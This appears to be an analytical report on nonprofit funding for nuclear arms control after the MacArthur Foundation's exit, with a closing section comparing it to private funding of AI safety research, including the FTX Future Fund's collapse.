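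The accounts through 2023 come from ProPublica's *Center For Arms Control And Non Proliferation*, a page of figures from tax filings. The 2024 accounts come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *2024 Tax Return Documents* (2025).

| Year | Gifts and grants received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.42 million | $1.21 million | $4.84 million |
| 2018 | $0.68 million | $1.21 million | $4.21 million |
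| 2019 | $1.57 million | $0.95 million | $5.37 million |
| 2020 | $0.42 million | $0.99 million | $5.21 million |
| 2021 | $0.65 million | $1.09 million | $5.30 million |
| 2022 | $1.34 million | $1.03 million | $5.03 million |
| 2023 | $1.38 million | $1.18 million | $5.87 million |
| 2024 | $1.11 million | $1.49 million | $6.19 million |

The Center's yearly income varies widely because charities generally record a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it, so averages over several years are a better guide. The Center took in about $1.02 million a year in gifts and grants from 2017 to 2020, and about $1.12 million a year from 2021 to 2024. Prices were roughly 17 percent higher in the second period, so its income from donors fell slightly in real terms, but by much less than the loss of MacArthur's grant alone would have caused.

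A closing grant from MacArthur may have raised the 2021 or 2022 figure. It is unlikely to explain the Center's income in 2023 and 2024, because MacArthur had made its last decisions by then. The Center also spent more. Its pay and benefits rose from about $731,000 in 2023 to $980,000 in 2024, and 15 people worked for it at some point that year.

In early 2024 Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable" and would adjust. Three years earlier he had reason to stress the danger because he was writing to raise money, and in 2024 he still hoped that MacArthur might reconsider. The Center's accounts are more consistent with his 2024 statement.

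When the news came, the Center held more than $5 million in net assets, an advantage many small groups lack. Part of that came from a gain of about $1.1 million on assets it sold in 2017. Its investments brought in $171,000 in 2024, about half the amount of the lost grant. It was still publishing in the autumn of 2026.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation may soon lose another funder, however. In December 2024 the Carnegie Corporation awarded it a two-year grant for educating Congress, due to run out in December 2026. Carnegie's *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (2024) lists the award under the title "a final grant", which may mean only that Carnegie will not renew this project.

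The Arms Control Association has less in reserve. In the year to June 2025 it took in $1.49 million and spent $1.69 million, according to ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*. Its net assets of $1.32 million would cover about nine months of spending. It had received a Preserve grant, and the Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants* lists $50,000 to the association for "Securing Institutional Future". The association takes no money from the American government, so it depends on foundations and individual donors.

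The Stimson Center, by contrast, raised $14.9 million in 2024 and spent $13.7 million (ProPublica, *Henry L Stimson Center*). Stimson works on many subjects besides nuclear weapons, so these totals would not show whether its nuclear programme had shrunk while the organisation as a whole grew.

### How large was MacArthur's share?

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding range from about a third to almost half. Toma estimated that MacArthur gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32 percent of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. Inside Philanthropy put the Big Bet at $20 million a year, which would be 43 percent of Toma's total. MacArthur reportedly put its own share at about 45 percent.

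These estimates mostly describe the same money, averaged over different periods. Toma's figure of $15 million a year covers seven years, including 2014, before the Big Bet raised MacArthur's giving, and comes to $105 million. The higher figure of $20 million a year covers five years and comes to $100 million.

Another estimate, which circulates among donors interested in catastrophic risks, is that total funding fell from $50 million to $30 million a year. It assumes that nobody replaced any of MacArthur's $20 million. Toma, by contrast, forecast a gap of only $5 million a year after 2023, because she subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy, a newer grant maker, expected to give. If that money did not arrive, her figures would put the gap at $15 million.

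These figures are averages across the field and don't measure the share of the money that small policy groups could apply for, which mattered most to organisations on the exposed edge of Toma's map.

### The totals fell before MacArthur left

The Peace and Security Funding Map, the database Toma used, records grants by year. Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, quoted the map's totals for nuclear issues in its question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

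| Year | Nuclear grants recorded | What MacArthur was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | First full year of the Big Bet |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | Board adds money to protect existing agreements |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | Big Bet under way |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | Big Bet under way |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | Decides at the end of the year to leave |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | Announces its exit and starts the capstone |

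Recorded funding fell by $56.5 million between 2018 and 2021, and $50.2 million of that fall came before MacArthur announced its exit. MacArthur alone could not have caused a fall that large. In 2017 it gave $26.0 million across all its peace and security grants, according to Candid's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019). Even if it had spent the whole amount on nuclear work and then stopped, about half of the fall would remain unexplained.

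However, the fall in funding is probably smaller than it looks, because the database appears to count the full value of a multi-year grant in the year a foundation awards it. A three-year grant of $3 million made in 2018 would add $3 million to that year's total and nothing to 2019 or 2020, although the recipient spends $1 million a year. A few such awards could have produced the peak of 2017–18. Averaging over three years reduces this effect, but funding still fell from $67.5 million a year in 2016–18 to $36.8 million a year in 2019–21.

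The most recent totals are also likely to be incomplete, because foundations send in their data over several years. Candid's published index gave $48.1 million for nuclear issues in 2017, in 203 grants, while the total Manifold quoted for that year was 50 percent higher. If the 2021 figure later grew by as much as the 2017 figure did, it would reach about $41 million. That would erase most of the fall since 2016, but not the fall since 2018.

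The database may also have changed what it counts. In Candid's index, nuclear issues made up 11 percent of the $435.4 million given for peace and security in 2017. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, an opinion article published in the Chronicle of Philanthropy in autumn 2022, used the same database and put the share for 2021 below 1 percent. If $27.2 million was less than 1 percent, the total was above $2.7 billion, more than six times the 2017 figure. The database is much more likely to have added other kinds of donor than foundations are to have increased their giving sixfold. Comparisons between years and precise figures for MacArthur's share are therefore risky. Its $26.0 million in 2017 would be at most 54 percent of Candid's published nuclear total but at most 36 percent of the later one.

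Funding in 2017 and 2018 appears to have been unusually high. *Nuclear Security*, an earlier overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the giving of several major American foundations at about $30 million a year. If Toma's average of $47 million covers 2014 to 2020, the totals in the table imply about $22 million a year for 2014 and 2015. By that measure, funding in 2021 had returned to roughly its level before the Big Bet, before adjusting for inflation.

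Organisations were still spending grants from the peak years in 2019 and 2020, so a fall in new awards would have reached their budgets in about 2021, just as MacArthur announced that it was leaving. Grantees may therefore have blamed MacArthur for a shortage that other funders had helped to cause, though the totals do not show which ones.

The funding series quoted on Manifold ends in 2021, two years before MacArthur's last payments. Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2024 or later, so how far funding fell after MacArthur's money ran out has not been measured.

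### Did the experts leave?

In June 2022 Toma wrote that she had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause "a massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She also expected the field to lose influence over policy. She knew the field well, but her job was to bring more donors into it.

Four years later, the evidence does not show that organisations collapsed. The Center, the Arms Control Association and the Stimson Center all continued to operate, and the Center expanded. Toma mentioned one merger, between the campaign groups Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, but they had already planned it when she wrote, while capstone money was still arriving. The accounts of three organisations can't represent all 94, though, and MacArthur chose to protect two of the three. Small groups with one large funder were the most likely to have failed.

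Her forecast was about people, and there is very little data to test it. The best evidence is that a few capstone grantees said recent recruits were leaving first. ORS Impact gave no number, and it stopped interviewing in July 2024. Nobody appears to have counted nuclear policy jobs outside government before and after the exit, or followed the careers of the people MacArthur had supported. Tax filings show what an organisation spends on pay, but not whether its experts have moved to other subjects.

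"Irreversible" is even harder to test, because a field can recover after losing funders. Persbo and Seyle cite a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice president, showing that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Experts from those years still went on to run the Nunn–Lugar programme and argue for New START. But during those earlier losses, Carnegie and MacArthur were still paying for fellowships and university centres. The effect of losing young people now might not be obvious until the 2040s, when those who left at 30 would have been old enough to be senior negotiators.

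The cuts that the Trump administration began in 2025 will make the effect of MacArthur's exit harder to isolate, since either could have driven experts out of the field. Daryl Kimball's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (Arms Control Association, 2025) describes layoffs at the Energy Department, a plan to merge the State Department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, and the withdrawal of federal grants from outside researchers. Former grantees who might have moved into government after 2023 found that it was cutting specialists too.

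## Who replaced the money, and the field in 2026

MacArthur's last nuclear projects ended in mid-2024, and no donor is known to have replaced it on the same scale. The Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund and the Nuclear Threat Initiative stayed in the field. Most of the new donors see nuclear war as one of several catastrophes that could cripple humanity. They do not publish full totals, but they and their partners have announced about $3 million in nuclear grants since 2025, compared with the $15–20 million a year that MacArthur used to give.

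### The funders that stayed

Louise Richardson, a terrorism scholar and former head of the University of Oxford, became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York in 2023 and kept its nuclear programme. In *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026), Carnegie called itself the field's largest philanthropic funder and said it had made about $180 million in nuclear grants since 1983. That is roughly a third of what MacArthur gave over nearly the same period. The 20 grants Carnegie announced that January ranged from $300,000 to $800,000, and the largest went to Princeton.

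Carl Robichaud estimated Carnegie's nuclear giving at about $10 million a year in 2014, and prices have risen by more than a third since then. Carnegie may have made other nuclear grants in 2026, but nothing suggests it raised its giving to cover MacArthur's departure. By July 2026 Carnegie had renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's yearly review, *2025 Impact Report* (2026).

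Ploughshares Fund is shrinking. Its *Form 990* (2026), the tax filing for the year to June 2025, shows spending of $7.6 million, down from $9.7 million a year earlier. Its grants fell faster, from $4.4 million to $3.1 million, and went to 46 organisations. The fund spent $2.4 million more than it took in, after a shortfall of $4.6 million the year before. It still had $21.6 million in net assets, but donors had restricted the use of all but $1.5 million.

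Ploughshares' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 58 grants for the same year. The smallest was $2,000 for art workshops, the largest was $190,000 for a network of women peacebuilders, and the median was about $50,000. A typical Ploughshares grant would not cover the full cost of employing one specialist in Washington for a year, so its grantees need several funders at once.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has more money than either grant maker's nuclear programme. It spent $23.2 million in 2025, but only $6.8 million of that went to its two nuclear programmes. It spent $4.8 million on biological threats and $4.1 million on communications and public education. Individuals supplied 47 percent of its income and foundations 31 percent. It mostly does its own work, so its growth does little to help a university centre or campaign group that has lost a grant.

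### Longview and the $10 million

MacArthur's departure prompted Longview Philanthropy, a London-based organisation that advises wealthy donors, to enter the field. It began looking for nuclear projects to fund in December 2021. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington policy organisation, mainly for work on weapons policies that would make a conflict less likely to turn nuclear. In September 2022 Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants for more than a decade, joined full-time to lead the programme.

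In her 2022 forecast, Alexandra Toma counted on $10 million a year from Longview. Longview had no fixed budget, and wrote in its own announcement that it could fund $10 million of projects if its staff found or created enough good ones. It did not promise that sum every year.

The grants Longview has announced fall well short of that. In 2024 its Emerging Challenges Fund, which covers a range of catastrophic risks, gave the Council on Strategic Risks $210,000 and the Pacific Forum $50,000 for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. Longview also contributed at most $2.4 million to a joint round of grants in January 2026. With the 2022 grant, the total is at most $4.3 million in about four years. The true figure is probably higher, because Longview directs money from private donors who need not disclose it, but there is no public evidence that it reached $10 million in any year. If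 it did not, Toma's forecast of a $5 million annual gap was too low.

### The donors' consortium

In April 2025, Richardson announced a new consortium of nuclear funders at a conference (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). It planned to spend $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie pledged up to $4 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025), and Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor pledged the rest. Even if the consortium spends it all, the other members will add only about $3 million a year.

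Applicants send one proposal to Carnegie, which passes it to the other members. Each member decides for itself what to support, and several can share the cost of a project. The first round drew nearly 500 applications, from which the members chose 12 projects for grants totaling $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

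Carnegie's list of its own grants shows that it paid about $3.0 million towards eight of the projects, or 55 percent of the round. Longview and the other donors paid the remaining $2.45 million. Longview supported ten projects, and Founders Pledge gave $40,000 to one, a British mediation charity's work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals.

Founders Pledge does more outside the consortium. It reported in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that donors gave its programme $10.8 million in 2025, but that sum also covers AI, biological risks and a fund that saves money for future use. It gave the size of two nuclear grants, $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war and $250,000 for talks among Americans, Russians and Chinese.

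| Funder | Latest published sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation | $8.2 million | 20 grants announced in January 2026 |
| Ploughshares Fund | $3.1 million | All grants in the year to June 2025 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6.8 million | Its own two nuclear programmes in 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | At most $2.4 million | Its share of the consortium's first round |
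| Founders Pledge | About $0.7 million | Two grants in 2025 and its share of one consortium project |
| PAX sapiens | No separate figure | Support for five consortium projects |

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has since joined the consortium. In April 2026 the members opened a second round, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

### How the new donors choose

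Longview and Founders Pledge give most weight to the largest possible war. Longview wrote in 2022 that a nuclear war could, in the worst case, permanently destroy humanity's potential. It liked the Council on Strategic Risks partly because the group worked on conflict among the United States, Russia and China. Founders Pledge also tries to reduce competition among those three countries.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a terrorist's nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of going off each year. Suppose a war between the United States and Russia would kill a billion people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected deaths are 1,000 a year from terrorism and one million a year from war. A grant that made the war 1 percent less likely would save 10,000 lives a year on average, ten times as many as ending nuclear terrorism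 altogether.

The calculation's weakness is its assumption that the grant would cut the risk of war by 1 percent. If the cut were less than 0.1 percent, ending nuclear terrorism would save more lives, and no evaluation could measure a change that small. The calculation also treats the dangers as separate, although a smaller war could draw in the large powers.

This way of choosing favours research on deterrence, talks between rival powers and planning for what happens after a first nuclear strike. Three of the consortium's 12 projects concern nuclear weapons in space, and several others concern China. None is mainly about Iran or nuclear terrorism, and none is a public campaign. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists applied research, dialogue and training experts as the work the fund supports. The fund's managers will also consider proposals on other subjects, including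 the field's infrastructure.

Such donors have less reason to fund groups that work on the damage nuclear weapons have already done. Ploughshares gave $80,000 to an organisation that teaches about American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and $15,000 to the Union of Concerned Scientists to bring people from communities exposed to radiation to Washington. Congress expanded compensation for such communities in 2025. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had also pressed for it, so the grant deserves only part of the credit. The expansion helped thousands of people, but it would count for almost nothing in a ranking based on the risk of a world war.

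Carnegie's own grants are closer to the older pattern. Besides the consortium projects, it paid for fellowships, research at Harvard and Princeton, training for journalists and unofficial talks with Russians. Now that MacArthur has left the field, university centres depend more on Carnegie for this kind of support.

### Why Open Philanthropy stayed out

Open Philanthropy, the grant maker with the most money for preventing global catastrophes, had already considered nuclear policy in 2015. It published a short review that year, *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, to help decide whether the subject deserved deeper research. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

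The reviewers found that several large American foundations were already funding the field. They saw the largest gap in policy work outside the United States, but thought an American donor would find it hard to fill. The next largest gap was in advocacy within the United States.

They also doubted that more money would speed up cuts to the American and Russian arsenals. Both had shrunk fairly steadily since the Cold War, so progress might continue without new donors. The experts they consulted saw few openings for philanthropy while relations with Moscow were so tense.

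Open Philanthropy thought a war between the United States and Russia would be the most destructive, though very unlikely at the time. Most of the people it interviewed thought nuclear war was most likely in South Asia. Some scientists had estimated that smoke from a war between India and Pakistan could ruin harvests and threaten up to a billion people with starvation. Open Philanthropy thought this estimate was too high, partly because China held large grain reserves and people could eat crops normally fed to animals. A donor who cared most about the size of a war would therefore have had less reason to work on the conflict that the interviewees considered most likely.

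These findings gave Open Philanthropy little reason to make nuclear policy a main programme, and it put far more money into biosecurity and AI. Its view was reasonable in 2015, but the two main facts behind it have since changed. The largest foundation in the field has left, and the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons has expired. Coefficient Giving supports the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but NTI does not say whether the money is for nuclear work or its biological programme.

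### Is the gap a bargain?

Donors who compare causes often look for neglected ones, because the best projects in a crowded field probably have money already. On this view, MacArthur's departure meant that each new dollar would do more good. Longview argued in 2022 that the field would have many exceptional people whom new donors could support. The consortium's first round fits that prediction, since its members had received promising proposals totaling more than $68 million and funded $5.4 million, about 8 percent.

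The opposing argument is that most of the money spent on reducing nuclear risk would remain even if every private donor left. Toma estimated private nuclear grants at $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Governments spend far more on inspections, securing nuclear material and diplomacy. Nobody has a firm figure for all spending that reduces nuclear risk, but one rough guess is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with an average of about $4 billion. At that average, private grants would be about 1 percent of the total (47 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 1.2 percent).

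A common assumption about diminishing returns shows how much depends on the choice of total. Suppose that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1 ÷ S, where S is the amount already being spent. MacArthur gave about $15 million a year on Toma's estimate, so its exit changes the value of the next dollar as follows:

- **Counting private money only:** S falls from $47 million to $32 million, and the next dollar is worth 47 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.47 times as much, a rise of 47 percent.
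- **Counting all money:** S falls from $4,000 million to $3,985 million, and the next dollar is worth about 1.004 times as much, a rise of 0.4 percent.

Adding private and government funding together makes sense only if the two serve the same purpose. They are nearly interchangeable for guarding uranium, and Chris Wing thought the US government should pay for that work itself.

Governments do not pay for some work, such as criticism of their own weapons plans. In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) organised businesses, veterans and victims of past tests in Nevada, and the state's legislature unanimously urged Washington not to resume explosive nuclear testing. The resolution cannot bind the federal government, but no federal agency would have paid for the campaign. That October NTI held a workshop in Beijing on preventing accidental or unauthorised launches, and met Chinese officials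 there. American officials can also raise the subject with Beijing, but private visitors can explore it without committing Washington.

During the Iran negotiations, Princeton physicists with a Carnegie grant proposed a new core for Iran's Arak reactor so that it could not make weapons-grade plutonium, as Toma and a colleague recounted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. American government laboratories had the skills to design such a core, but the Princeton team could publish its idea and discuss it with Iranians without making an official offer.

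Private money alone is therefore the better measure for criticism, campaigning and unofficial talks, and total spending for securing nuclear material. The 47 percent rise is relative, so if grants achieved little before MacArthur left, a dollar worth 47 percent more still achieves little. The remaining donors may have picked up MacArthur's best projects first, so the unfunded ones could be weaker than average. The largest organisations are not in obvious need. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, held about $79 million in net assets in 2022, even after spending more than it took in that year. The case that grants are now a bargain is strongest for small groups and young specialists doing work no government would pay for.

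### New START expires

New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. That day, Ploughshares noted reports that Washington and Moscow were discussing whether to keep to the treaty's limits for another six months. A week later, the two governments had still not announced negotiations on a replacement.

The grantees had prepared for the date. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a report on avoiding a new arms race. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check future limits without on-site inspections of bases. The Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) describes 16 organisations' joint appeal, which produced more than 70,000 letters to Congress from about 16,000 people. It also cites a 2026 YouGov survey in which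 91 percent of registered voters wanted a new deal with Russia to keep or lower the limits. Campaigners published these results, and a poll cannot show how much voters care about the subject.

In 2026 senators had no agreement to approve, unlike in 2010, when the Senate had to vote on a treaty and grantees could concentrate their campaign on Johnny Isakson and Bob Corker. The decision to negotiate now belonged to two presidents, and letters to Congress could press them only indirectly.

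### Did less money help to end the treaty?

Efforts to cut weapons below New START's limits stalled while Carnegie, MacArthur, Hewlett and Ploughshares were all funding the field, so the timing does not support the idea that a shortage of grants ended the treaty. In 2013 the Pentagon concluded that the United States could safely cut its deployed long-range weapons to a third below those limits. President Obama would do so only if Russia did the same, and Vladimir Putin refused to negotiate.

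In 2020 President Trump's negotiators refused to extend New START without an agreement that included China. MacArthur's Big Bet was still running, and recorded nuclear grants had peaked two years earlier. The treaty survived because Joe Biden took office 16 days before it was due to expire and agreed with Putin to extend it by five years. By then MacArthur had decided to leave the field.

The treaty allowed only one extension, so the two governments needed a new agreement by 2026. They resumed talks in 2021, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped them the following year. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the two governments reached no agreement before the treaty expired. Trump spoke often of "denuclearization talks", but according to the Arms Control Association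 his officials never presented a real plan. The association, which campaigns for arms control, also faults Obama for making American cuts depend on Russia.

American grants could not have changed Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, and grantees failed to persuade Trump in 2020, when the field was better funded. At most, a larger field might have made it politically harder for Trump to let Putin's 2025 offer lapse. The funding shortage could matter more in future. If the two governments return to negotiations, they will need people who can design limits and inspections for a world in which China also has a large arsenal, and fewer grants now could mean fewer such people.

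### How far the field is to blame

In a 2025 essay on the Open Nuclear Network's site, Persbo and Seyle blame part of the funding crisis on the arms control community itself. They argue that it misjudges risk in both directions. Some of its members predicted imminent catastrophe when Russia invaded Ukraine, while others treated deterrence as beyond question. Few new people or ideas were coming in. Funders had begun to ask what their grants achieved, and the community did not adapt. When foundations left, many organisations turned to government funding, which later shrank as well. Arms control meanwhile lost much of its support from both American parties.

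They hold the donors partly responsible, suggesting that foundations compared urgent needs and measurable results without giving enough weight to how terrible a nuclear war would be. But they think donors will return only if the field changes its methods and assumptions, or if the donors change their expectations.

Part of this criticism is fair. MacArthur's evaluators also found that its grantees had trouble reaching the leaders who made the largest decisions, and that some barely understood the strategy they were meant to share. But the field lacks new people partly because it lacks money. Capstone grantees reported that recent recruits were the first to leave. The essay also appeared before the consortium's first round, and the $68 million in promising proposals suggests that ideas were not scarce. Employees of PAX sapiens wrote the essay. PAX sapiens belongs to the consortium and runs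 the Open Nuclear Network, so it has an interest in new methods as both a funder and a participant.

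## Who pays for AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Researchers look for ways to keep AI systems under their operators' control, and test whether a system could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Policy groups draft rules for developers and study how governments could check that others are keeping to an agreement to limit AI. Private donors pay for much of the work done outside companies and governments. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it decided against a major nuclear programme in 2015.

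AI safety funding is much larger than funding in the nuclear field. MacArthur spent roughly $550 million on peace and security grants over four decades. Coefficient expects to commit nearly twice that to AI safety in 2026.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most detailed count of private grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors publicly fund projects, so it is also one of the funders it counts. The bulletin's entries total about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is about twelve times Toma's estimate of annual private giving for nuclear issues.

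| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
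| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | $15 million | $40 million |
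| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | Including Manifund itself | $7 million | $33 million |

On these figures, Coefficient gave 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will give 54 percent in 2026 if the other donors carry out their plans. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, for example, its 2026 share would be 62 percent. By comparison, MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding was between a third and almost half.

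Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone round. Adding those sums to Coefficient's grants raises the share that depends on the couple to about 56 percent.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants wrote that Coefficient had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund's higher figure of $409 million is the total for two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. If the lower figure is right, Coefficient's share in 2025 was still 69 percent.

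The $1 billion for 2026 is harder to check. Coefficient wrote that it had committed $352 million in August, but by mid-October its public database listed only about $287 million in AI and related grants for the year. Manifund found that the database left out several of the largest grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will try to automate research on making AI systems behave as intended.

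Many of these grants also run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. The 2026 figure therefore overstates a single year's spending, as the nuclear totals for 2017–18 do.

The estimates for other funders are weaker still. In a summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund expected Longview to move $350 million that year, a figure it got by doubling six months of growth in a running total on Longview's website. By November it had cut the estimate to $200 million, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The $150 million difference is more than a quarter of what all the listed funders gave in 2025.

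Smaller errors make the bulletin's totals too high in some places and too low in others. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and other subjects. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to AI. The bulletin also counts some money twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. But it has no 2025 figure for Astralis and leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed about $7 million in grants for that year. These errors are too small to change the main finding that one couple supplies more than half of the money.

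### Dependence on one funder

Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient for now, but said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it hoped to raise money from a mixture of sources once it had shown results.

Other organisations list more funders. FAR.AI, a research group, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its 2025 commitments came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by AI companies. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, itself began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so the five funders may not all be independent of one another.

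Coefficient's staff think AI safety is shorter of grant makers than of money. In May 2026 one of its grant makers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why giving it to them should be difficult.

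The grant maker replied that some groups were waiting for a review and that others could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Some were also looking for other funders, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". Both sides have a point, since Coefficient may have more money than its staff can assess grants for, while a group that wants to depend on it less still struggles to raise funds.

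### What the totals leave out

AI companies employ many safety researchers, whose salaries appear in none of these figures and would be hard to add even with the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its research on safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) inside the business because the work has both public benefit and commercial value. For example, a method that stops a model from misleading its users prevents harm and also makes a better product.

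Companies also pay for outside work. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Adding these sums to foundation grants would make the field look richer and less dependent on Coefficient, but computing time doesn't cover researchers' salaries, and a company chooses which safeguards to campaign for.

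Governments also fund AI safety. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute now runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private donors. In the United States, two federal research agencies pay universities to study how AI systems work and how to control them, with awards of about $1.5 million each. This money belongs in an estimate of how much work is being done, but not in an estimate of how much the field could lose when a private donor leaves.

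The last problem is deciding what counts as AI safety. Foundations also fund work on biased algorithms, surveillance, jobs and public bodies' use of technology, which they usually call AI ethics or public-interest technology. Some of these harms are serious, and a group that wants independent audits of AI systems may be useful to both fields. But most of these grants concern how people use AI now, and Manifund leaves them out.

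### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already lost one large donor suddenly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its subjects but had not paid out all of it.

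In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them because Bankman-Fried's trading firm had used much of the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees more than three years' notice before the last projects ended, but Future Fund grantees had none. Some had already hired staff or left other jobs.

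Grantees that had already been paid also risked losing the money. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's managers to recover payments it made while insolvent if it got nothing of similar value in return, which makes donations an obvious target. In December 2022 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money voluntarily and warned that they might sue. Charities still holding FTX grants could not know whether they were free to spend them.

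The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, said it would return its $1.25 million. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and FTX's lawyers went to court in 2023 to find out more about the payments. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism groups, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which gifts do the most good, and many AI safety donors belong to it.)

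Open Philanthropy, the largest donor besides the Future Fund, invited applications from people who had lost their Future Fund grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered smaller sums quickly. But Open Philanthropy now faced many more requests, and it paused most new funding for work on long-term risks while it set a stricter standard for grants. Its resources had also shrunk because Facebook's parent company, Meta, had lost about two-thirds of its share value since January.

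The field's funding recovered within about two years. In 2024, Coefficient committed slightly more to AI than the Future Fund had committed in total across all subjects. These figures do not show whether the people who lost grants stayed in the field, and the recovery made the field more dependent on a single source. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Those working in AI safety may have learned this, but they have not yet been able to act on it.

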